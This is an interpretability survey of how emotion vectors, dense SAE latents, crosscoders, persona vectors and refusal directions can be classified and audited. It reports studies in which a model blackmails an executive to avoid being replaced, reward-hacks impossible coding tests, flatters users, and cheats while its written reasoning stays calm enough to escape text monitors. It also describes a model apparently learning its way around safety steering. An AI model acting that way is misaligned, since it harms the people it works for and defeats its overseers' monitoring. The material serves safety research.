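These scores don't establish a class of hidden emotional states, because the test examples were a tenth of the same generated data and shared any quirks of the training examples. When the researchers ran the probe on natural documents, it responded very weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses contained little discernible emotion. They suspected that the probe had learned those quirks, and they did not propose the class. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The model might also not need one, since its attention mechanism can look up the relevant earlier text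 whenever an emotion matters again.

The dialogues with hidden emotions yielded a different class from the one their design suggests. The researchers computed vectors for the concealed emotion, such as the anger of someone who is acting calm. The "anger" vector had little in common with the one computed from stories. It was most active when a person who had reason to be angry said something like "I am not angry". Steering with such vectors typically made characters deny the emotion.

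Steering with these vectors had at most a modest effect on how often the model blackmailed someone, whereas one might also expect a vector for hidden anger to make the model more aggressive. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore named the class "emotion deflection", meaning that the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. The name fits negative emotions better than positive ones, and the vectors also respond to some very positive prompts for unclear reasons.

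### Effects on preferences

The researchers next tested whether the story-based vectors affect what the model chooses. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between the two in every pair, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

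The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, if the model was equally likely to prefer either of two activities, a gain of 212 points for one would raise its chance of being preferred to about 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, the size of the shift closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

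However, the steering in the preference test was strong. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation (a strength of 0.5), and at that strength the model partly lost track of what it was reading. When the researchers steered with "blissful" and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called the activity "delightful and heartwarming" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the shift in scores may therefore come from the model misreading an activity rather than liking it more or less.

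### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The blackmail test needed far less steering. In a fictional company, the model plays an email assistant that is about to lose its place to another AI system. It learns from the company's emails that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being in a test to blackmail anyone in this scenario. Without steering, the snapshot resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. (Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives this as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper reports it for one.)

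| Steering, at 5% of a typical activation's length | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Steering slightly toward anger made blackmail more common, but steering strongly toward it made blackmail less common, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while the model's behaviour gets worse. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

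Both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the effect of "desperate". The ten clusters also don't always group emotions with similar effects, since "sad" and "desperate" both belong to Despair and Shame, but "desperate" made blackmail more common.

The results for cheating were similar. The researchers gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. They counted how often it got around the tests, for example by writing code that worked only for the tested inputs, which is called reward hacking. The rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

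With less "calm", the model's written reasoning included outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. With more "desperate", the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning stayed composed and showed no emotion. Those cases are the study's strongest argument for reading the vectors directly, because someone monitoring only the text would have had no emotional cue to act on.

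The sycophancy tests count against strengthening "calm" in general. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model disagreed politely, but when steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift. When steered strongly away from "calm", it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. Whether a vector should be classed as harmful or protective therefore depends on the behaviour in question.

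### Concepts of emotions, or emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on these vectors. They stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything, and their experiments don't address whether it could.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even the word "functional" goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that an emotion reorganises how a person thinks. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for some time. Brain-imaging studies have also not found one consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means.

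Their point about consistency is good, and the procedure strengthens it, because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector for fear no matter how much the individual cases differ. Their claim that the model's attention doesn't narrow has less support, because the steering experiments measured what the model wrote and chose and didn't test for changes in attention. For a taxonomy, "representation of the concept of desperation" is the safer label. It's compatible with both views, and the entry can list the effects on blackmail and cheating separately.

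### Only the concepts on the list

The procedure returns a vector for every word it receives, whether or not the model treats that word as a separate concept. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so they hardly count as two classes. The vectors also depend on which words are on the list, because each one is measured against the average of all the others. In the toy example, adding grief with a mean activation of (4, −5, 2) moves the overall mean to (4, −1, 2). The vector for fear then becomes (0, 0, 1) after the first subtraction and zero after the second, although the model has not changed.

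One extra word among 171 would matter much less, but the make-up of the whole list affects the results. In Hollowell's replication, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the negative side of the valence axis. Human ratings of the words predicted at least as strong a tilt, so the tilt came from the list and is not evidence about Gemma's outlook. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the second axis's typical correlation with arousal dropped from 0.67 to 0.43.

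The list's omissions are a more serious problem for an audit. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent states such as hunger and physical soreness, which they didn't include. Researchers could easily add those words, but a state peculiar to AI systems may have no ordinary word. During one long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. If the model also has a more specific representation of running out of tokens, this procedure would miss it and return the nearest emotion on the list.

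## Building classes from components found in the model: dense latents in Gemma 2

Researchers can also start with components that a tool has extracted from the model, rather than with a list of concepts, and then look for classes among them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did this for a group of sparse autoencoder latents that many researchers had regarded as errors. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, mostly using ready-made dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer.

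### Why dense latents looked like errors

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents seem unexpected in a method that assumes most concepts are absent most of the time, and the passages that activate them rarely have an obvious theme.

The way researchers train dictionaries gives another reason for suspicion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a common sparsity penalty depends on the number of active latents per token but not on how the activity is spread among them. Ten latents average one active latent per token if each is active on 10% of tokens, or if one is active on 91% and the other nine on 1% each. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training can produce a dense latent whenever one helps with reconstruction.

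When Smith and colleagues also penalised the square of each latent's frequency, dense latents largely disappeared, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. (The squares add up to 0.10 in the first case above and 0.83 in the second.) But the researchers weren't sure this was an improvement, because the lost latents might have represented something meaningful, or the penalty might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret.

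Anthropic's interpretability team had also often assumed that dense latents were noise. *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the team inspected the ten densest latents in a dictionary of 30 million and found plausible interpretations for six.

### Removing the subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested the suspicion that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They trained a dictionary on layer 25, the model's last, and identified the subspace that its dense latents span, which contains every combination of their directions. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If the suspicion were right, the new dictionary should have had about as many dense latents as the old one, but it had almost none.

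Removing any subspace might have had this effect, so the researchers also removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. The dictionary trained on those activations still had far more dense latents than the one trained with the dense subspace removed. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't get rid of them.

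The test shows that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, but not that each latent is a unit the model uses. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the dense subspace stays much the same when the random seed changes, but the individual latents do not. The evidence is therefore stronger for a real subspace than for any particular latent in it, although the taxonomy classifies individual latents.

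### Pairs of opposite latents

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose a model records its progress through a paragraph as a number between −3 and 3 along one line. Because a latent's strength can't be negative, a latent pointing in the positive direction can represent +2 but is inactive at −2. The dictionary needs a second latent for negative values, so one of the two is active at almost every token.

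To measure the pairing, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, and took the highest product as the latent's score. A pair with similarities of −0.95 and −0.98 scores 0.93. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9.

The pairing comes largely from the tool. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives such pairs from the training objective for data that vary along a single line, and shows that they disappear if strengths can be negative. Anthropic found no opposite pairs among its own dense entries, which came from a transcoder, a tool that imitates the model's feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding an activation.

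Opposite directions don't imply opposite meanings either. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes latents that can be positive or negative. Interventions on the two sides had opposing effects, but a judge in a blinded audit could rarely name opposite meanings for them. Dense latents are often better classified as pairs than singly, since both members of a pair lie along the same line and a catalogue that lists them separately counts that line twice.

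### Six classes and their rules

Sun and colleagues wrote an automatic test for each class. They describe the cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | What its members track | Membership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
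| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the changes under steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Parts of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
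| Meaningful-word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
| Principal-component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The cutoff of 0.4 is low, because a correlation of that size accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. But the position latents formed groups separate from the rest, so the exact cutoff matters less. The test uses distance from the last newline as a stand-in for position in the paragraph. When the researchers inserted extra newlines as formatting, the paragraph latents did not respond to them, so these latents seem to track real paragraphs.

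A matrix turns the model's final residual stream into token scores. Some directions in the stream have little direct effect on those scores, and the nullspace rule uses the ten weakest. These directions can still change how confident the model is, because the model rescales the whole residual stream before applying the matrix. Suppose the part that determines the scores has length 3 and the nullspace part, at right angles to it, has length 4, so the total length is 5. If the model rescales the total to 1, the part that determines the scores shrinks to 0.6. Without the nullspace part, it would be 1, so the scores would be further apart and the prediction more certain.

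Sun and colleagues found this effect in the real model. Removing certain nullspace directions changed the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The change shrank considerably when they held the rescaling factor fixed. However, some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. The rule identifies where a latent points, so membership in the class doesn't guarantee that a latent regulates confidence. The researchers also ran the entropy test only on latents with a share above 0.3, so it provides no evidence about members between 0.2 and 0.3.

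The meaningful-word class has a different weakness. Narrower categories, such as verbs, predicted the latents' activity poorly, so the researchers merged five of them and reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers. Because they chose the merged category after seeing the others fail, the result is worth testing on new text.

The principal-component class gives the least information about what its latents mean. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. In the later study, this alignment held mainly for the first direction, which one pair of latents reconstructs. Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret these latents.

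### Applying the rules to two invented latents

Suppose a latent in layer 5 is active on 25% of tokens. Its rank correlation is −0.62 with the distance from the last full stop and −0.43 with the distance from the last newline. The negative signs mean that it responds most strongly near the start of a sentence or paragraph. It passes both tests, which happens often because full stops and newlines tend to occur together. The researchers break ties with a fixed order based on their confidence in each test:

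1. position in the input
2. position in the sentence
3. alphabet
4. nullspace
5. context-binding
6. position in the paragraph
7. meaningful-word
8. principal-component

The latent therefore counts as sentence-tracking. It would be a position latent either way.

A second latent, in layer 25, is active on 12% of tokens. Its encoder vector has length 5, and the component in the ten weakest directions has length 1.05. The share is 1.05/5 = 0.21, just enough for the nullspace class. Of the 100 tokens it promotes most, 88 begin with "p", two short of what the alphabet rule requires. With those two, it would pass both tests and be classed as an alphabet latent, because that class comes first in the order. With a share of 0.19 and still only 88 tokens, it would have no class. A catalogue should therefore give the scores along with the label, to show how close a latent is to the thresholds.

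### Latents that stand for different things in different texts

Some dense latents in the middle layers are active on long stretches of text, and activity often switches from one member of a pair to the other when the topic changes. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Descriptions written by a language model show the same pattern. The model was given five passages that activated a latent in this pair. Its descriptions were specific when the passages came from one text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, and vague when they came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

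Sun and colleagues used steering to test whether these directions affect what Gemma writes. They gave it the beginning of a text, at least 400 tokens long, and collected the phrases in it on which each member of a pair was active. Gemma then continued the text three times, once without steering and once steered towards each member. To steer, they removed the component along the pair's line from the activation at the last token, then added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which member's phrases each continuation resembled more, with "unclear" as a third option.

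The membership rule counts only judgements that steering changed. If 60 judgements changed, 49 of them in the intended direction, the pair would score 82%. A score near 50% would suggest that steering had no systematic effect. One pair in layer 13 scored 81.5%, and another in layer 12 scored 76.5%, barely above the cutoff.

For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge rated about 2–5% of outcomes unclear when it compared the continuations with phrases from the same text, and 53–80% when the phrases came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents work like registers, or temporary storage slots, that hold whichever idea is currently active.

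I think the steering result is convincing evidence that the directions influence the topic, but weaker evidence for registers. If a latent had the fixed meaning "background information rather than news", steering towards it would produce casino facts in one text and healthcare facts in another. A judge who compared the casino facts with phrases about healthcare would still call the match unclear. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such an abstract meaning.

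On either reading, an entry for one of these latents can't list a topic as its content. An auditor who saw only the first text might label the latent "casino facts" and would then misread it in other texts.

### Unclassified latents and different cutoffs

Sun and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense latents and give no exact count. They explained a larger share in layer 25, where nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. Some of the unexplained latents may be noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Others may span the same space as the model's real dense representations without aligning with any of them. The taxonomy can't distinguish these cases.

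The 10% cutoff for density also determines which latents are eligible. Of the 114 latents in layer 25 that pass the alphabet rule, only 21 are dense. The rest include narrower latents, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens. The cutoff therefore separates latents that someone studying letters would group together. The dense examples the paper lists, for letters such as R, M and T, are active on 11–16% of tokens, so a 20% cutoff would exclude all of them.

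A higher cutoff would also remove many of the meaningful-word latents. In the first five layers, the number of dense latents jumps at some points when the cutoff is 5% or 10%, but not when it is 20% or 30%. Most of the extra latents are meaningful-word latents. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps to chance variation in dictionary training. In the middle layers, the share of dense latents is stable from layer to layer at every cutoff they tried. They don't report how many latents would change class if the cutoffs for class membership moved.

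At both 10% and 20%, the dense subspaces fall into three groups of similar layers: 0–4, 10–22 and the last few. Early dense latents mostly track the current token and its position, middle ones track more conceptual content, and late ones control the output. The middle group covers roughly 40–88% of the model's depth, close to the workspace band in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (38–92%), although the two studies measured different things in very different models.

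### Compared with starting from a list of concepts

Unlike the emotion procedure, this method starts from components found in the model, so it doesn't create a vector for a concept the model doesn't use. It also led to classes that few people would have listed in advance, such as directions that adjust confidence through rescaling. The method still depends on assumptions. The dictionary's design determines which components are available to classify, and Sun and colleagues looked for position and entropy signals partly because earlier studies had found them.

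The larger drawback for an auditor is that none of the six classes corresponds to a kind of harm. The nullspace class comes closest, since one pair's activity closely follows the model's uncertainty, but the auditor can calculate that uncertainty directly from the output probabilities. The classes are more useful for identifying latents to ignore. The alphabet figures imply about 105 dense latents in layer 25, so on average at least ten are active on each token. An auditor looking for signs of deception can skip the ones known to track letters or position.

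Smith and colleagues compared SAE latents with an ordinary linear probe for detecting harmful requests, a concept known in advance. The probe was almost perfect, even on new types of jailbreak. The best single latents did worse. Small combinations of latents nearly matched the probe on familiar data but not on the new jailbreaks.

Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on these results, objects that they don't show whether the dictionary divided the activations well. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better detector, because the detector's success also depends on whether a few of the dictionary's concepts together match what the people who labelled the data meant by "harmful". This objection seems right, but it doesn't help someone choose a monitor.

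Latents did help the team find a flaw in their data that they hadn't thought to look for. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe trained on the uncorrected data could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a request was safe.

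## Testing whether classes depend on training history

The dense latents came from one small Gemma model, and the emotion vectors mainly from one version of Claude. Developers keep training their models, so anyone who relies on such classes needs to know whether they still apply to the next checkpoint. An investigator tracing when an unwanted behavior began also has to follow a class back through earlier checkpoints, where it may look different or not exist yet.

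Asking whether a class depends on training combines three questions:

- Does the model represent the property before post-training?
- If so, does the representation keep its direction afterwards?
- Does it keep its effect on what the model does?

Steering and probing can give different results. Suppose a base model represents flattery along (1, 0) and the finished assistant represents it along (0.6, 0.8). The class existed before post-training, but its direction has turned by about 53 degrees. The old vector still works for steering, though less efficiently, since adding 10 units of it raises the projection onto the new direction by 6. It is less reliable for monitoring. The activation (3, 4) lies entirely along the new direction, with a projection of 5, but its projection onto the old vector is only 3, so a monitor using the old vector with a threshold of 4 would miss the flattery. Conversely,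 if a direction stays the same but later layers stop responding to it, a probe works as before and steering has no effect.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models so that researchers can compare them. Separate dictionaries would make the comparison unreliable, since even two dictionaries for the same model can differ in more than half of their latents. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested how far researchers can trust their results, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

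Both models read the same text *x*. The crosscoder takes their two activations together and computes one strength *f<sub>j</sub>* for each latent *j*. It then rebuilds each activation with a separate set of directions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

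The strengths are the same in both equations, but each latent has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. Training reduces the two reconstruction errors together with a penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction serves no purpose, and the penalty shrinks that direction towards length zero. Researchers can therefore classify latents by comparing the two lengths:

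$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A latent counts as "chat-only" if Δ is between 0.9 and 1, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is below 0.1. For example, if the chat direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0.1, then Δ = ½(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975 and the latent is chat-only. If the base direction had length 1.8 instead, Δ would be 0.55 and the latent would be shared.

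Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty largely produced the three separate groups that researchers saw when they plotted Δ for all latents. Those groups had made the classes look natural.

### Two ways to get a false "chat-only" label

One error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a base direction needed for reconstruction. Suppose a concept adds 1.5 to the chat model's activation along some direction and 0.45 to the base model's, and for simplicity, the latent's strength and λ are both 1. The loss for a base direction of length *b* is then (0.45 − *b*)² + *b*, which is smallest when *b* is 0. The loss for a chat direction of length *c* is (1.5 − *c*)² + *c*, which is smallest when *c* is 1. The latent therefore has no base direction and a Δ of 1, so it counts as chat-only, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. The missing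 0.45 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which different latents reconstruct the same concept in the two models. Suppose both models represent the concept equally strongly, but the crosscoder has one latent with only a chat direction and another with only a base direction. If both directions have length 1 and both latents have strength 1, the total penalty is 2. A single shared latent would also have a penalty of 2, so the penalty does not favor it. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

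To detect these errors, they took each chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model and calculated what multiple of it would best match the base model's activations. If **c**<sub>i</sub> is the contribution at token *i* and **a**<sub>i</sub> is the base model's activation there, the best multiple is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{c}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}_i}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{c}_i\|^2}$$

They did the same for the chat model and divided the first number by the second. In the shrinkage example, the two numbers are 0.45 and 1.5, so the ratio is 0.3. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

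This ratio doesn't show which error occurred, so Minder and colleagues also calculated two narrower versions. The error ratio measures the latent's presence in what the crosscoder failed to rebuild, where a shrunken direction would appear. The reconstruction ratio measures its presence in what the crosscoder did rebuild, where other latents may have replaced it. They called a latent "chat-specific" only if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio was below 0.2. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.7 and an error ratio of 0.1 would fail because of decoupling, and one with ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 would fail because of shrinkage.

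Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents.

### Changing the sparsity method

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak base directions to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept split between two latents uses up two of the allowed active latents instead of one.

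The new crosscoder had the same average number of active latents (100) and produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them were chat-specific. The researchers also compared the 3,176 original chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest Δ. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cut-off they tried, so the improvement doesn't depend on the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.2. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models that other developers had trained for reasoning or medicine.

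A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on the model's behaviour. To measure this effect, the researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the predictions, while the half with the lowest closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest, but ranking the latents by the two ratios instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK did.

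All latents together closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more than 59% over whole responses. A catalogue of chat-only latents therefore leaves out much of what distinguishes the assistant from its base model.

Many of the latents that BatchTopK found have recognisable roles in an assistant. One responds when the user says something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was about 57 when someone asked the model when it was scared, and 16 when the question was about people. Several others are related to refusal but have different triggers. A latent for stereotyping responded to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly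 on tokens that mark the boundaries between speakers, so a monitor that skips those tokens could miss them.

A concept correctly labeled "chat-specific" may still have existed before post-training. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started responding to different text. For example, a base model might represent falsehood when a character in a novel lies, and the chat model might also represent it when a user gets a fact wrong. If the crosscoder's training text contained many mistaken users and few lying characters, the concept could look new.

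When the later training is narrow, a simpler comparison of activations before and after it can work. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that their difference from the original model's can reveal the subject. Researchers often use narrow training to create models with known defects. A class that an auditor finds easily in such a model may be harder to find in a model given ordinary post-training.

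### Persona vectors through pretraining

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it shows only two points in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues followed four character traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) across 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model.

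A persona vector is a direction associated with a character trait. Researchers usually find one by instructing an assistant to show the trait and then its opposite, and taking the difference between the average activations. Base models don't reliably follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had them continue text describing a character, such as Alex, who intends to cause harm and has found a neighbour's wallet. The averages included only continuations that a second model judged to make sense and show the intended trait.

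The first usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through OLMo's pretraining. The model may have represented the traits sooner, but earlier checkpoints produced incoherent text or failed to express the traits, so the researchers had nothing to average. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In Apertus, the vectors were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

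The directions changed considerably after that. In OLMo, the cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, though this is still far above chance. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Most of the change happened early. These comparisons were all between pretraining checkpoints, so they don't show how much post-training changed the directions.

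Even so, vectors from early in OLMo's training could steer the finished assistant towards the same traits, though later vectors generally had larger effects. As in the flattery example, a partial overlap may be enough for steering, so the success of an early vector doesn't show that the trait's direction stayed the same during training.

The meaning of the vectors also shifted. The researchers sorted the "evil" continuations by motive, such as personal gain or sadism, and found that sadism became more common early in pretraining in both models. The sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid directly addressing a problematic view in OLMo, but not in Apertus. An auditor comparing "evil" vectors from two checkpoints could therefore be comparing vectors that represent somewhat different things.

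Post-training weakened some of the effects. In OLMo, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, suppressed only impoliteness. Evil and sycophancy weakened after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference.

"Evil" was the exception in Apertus. Vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant, even though they had worked on the checkpoints they came from. Later vectors worked better, which suggests that the assistant still responded to a direction for evil, but not to the earlier one. That explanation is uncertain, because the vectors in Apertus changed direction less overall than those in OLMo. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training only adjusts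 the "volume" of a persona that pretraining has set. This describes the OLMo results well but doesn't fully account for the result for evil in Apertus.

The effects were also modest. In a test on base models, steering with "evil" vectors from three kinds of text raised the average score for evil from 1.6 to between about 11 and 14 out of 100, though scores varied widely between answers. These vectors clearly contain information about the trait, but a higher average doesn't mean they control every response.

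### Refusal across training stages

Refusal seems to depend more on post-training than these traits do. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found no working refusal direction in the base version of a small OLMo model but found one after supervised fine-tuning and at later stages. This is probably because a base model's training text contains many villains and flatterers but few speakers who decline requests the way an assistant does.

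The usual subtraction of averages gives a "refusal direction" even for a base model, whether or not the model uses it to refuse. This matters for interpreting *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The study post-trained each model in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning that included reasoning, and ORPO, which uses preferred and rejected answers.

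Each of the three methods produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Qwen, the refusal direction was largest in layers 22–30 after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the whole network after training with reasoning. An auditor who takes the vector and layer from a differently trained version of the model could therefore get both wrong.

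Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether a refusal vector calculated after supervised fine-tuning still works on models that then go through several kinds of preference training. When they applied the vector to these models, refusals generally rose along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. Ordinary DPO had made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, because its training data sometimes rewarded compliance, but the vector still worked.

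Bhalla and colleagues steered the model with the vector to make refusals more common while it learned from the preferred answers. After this training, the same vector influenced refusals less. Calculating a new vector from the trained model only partly solved the problem, so the old vector being out of date couldn't fully explain the loss. They suspect that the model learned a way around the steering. When they steered on the rejected answers instead, the vector stayed more useful. A developer who trains a model with a safety vector should therefore check that vector again before using it as a monitor.

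Models with different training histories may also behave alike at one stage, then respond differently to the same further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that received different data near the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, their refusal rates were closely matched. After the same DPO procedure, the version labelled "safety" refused harmful requests significantly more often than four of the other five. The study measured behaviour and used a single DPO run per version for this comparison, so it doesn't show which internal states differed.

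### Old concepts in new places

Post-training can also leave a concept in place but change when it becomes active. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the J-space, the set of representations a model is poised to put into words. They gave a Claude model and its base version nine messages in which a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words such as "grief" and "sorry" topped the J-space readout in both models during their replies. In the post-trained model, these words were also prominent while it was reading the user's message. A monitor that checked only the user's turn would therefore have found the concept mainly in the post-trained model.

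A second experiment shows that a representation can appear without changing the answer. The researchers asked the model to choose between two defensible options, then wrote the start of its next answer, choosing the option it had rejected. Right after this opening, the word "BUT" was much more prominent in the post-trained model's readout than in the base model's. The post-trained model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. "BUT" might mark a conflict with the model's preferences, but an auditor couldn't use it to predict that the model would change course.

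When Gurnee and colleagues told the base and post-trained models not to think about something while copying a sentence, both represented it anyway in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the post-trained model's readout in 93% of trials and in the base model's in 17%. For "damn", the figures were 82% and 30%. None of these words appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model registers its failure. But because nearly every attempt failed, the experiment can't separate a response to the failure from a response to the instruction.

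The most useful comparison for investigating misconduct uses four checkpoints of the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts, began its answer with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the readout. These words were almost absent in the original model but were already common after training on documents that described cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made them more common, and later safety training reduced them without eliminating them.

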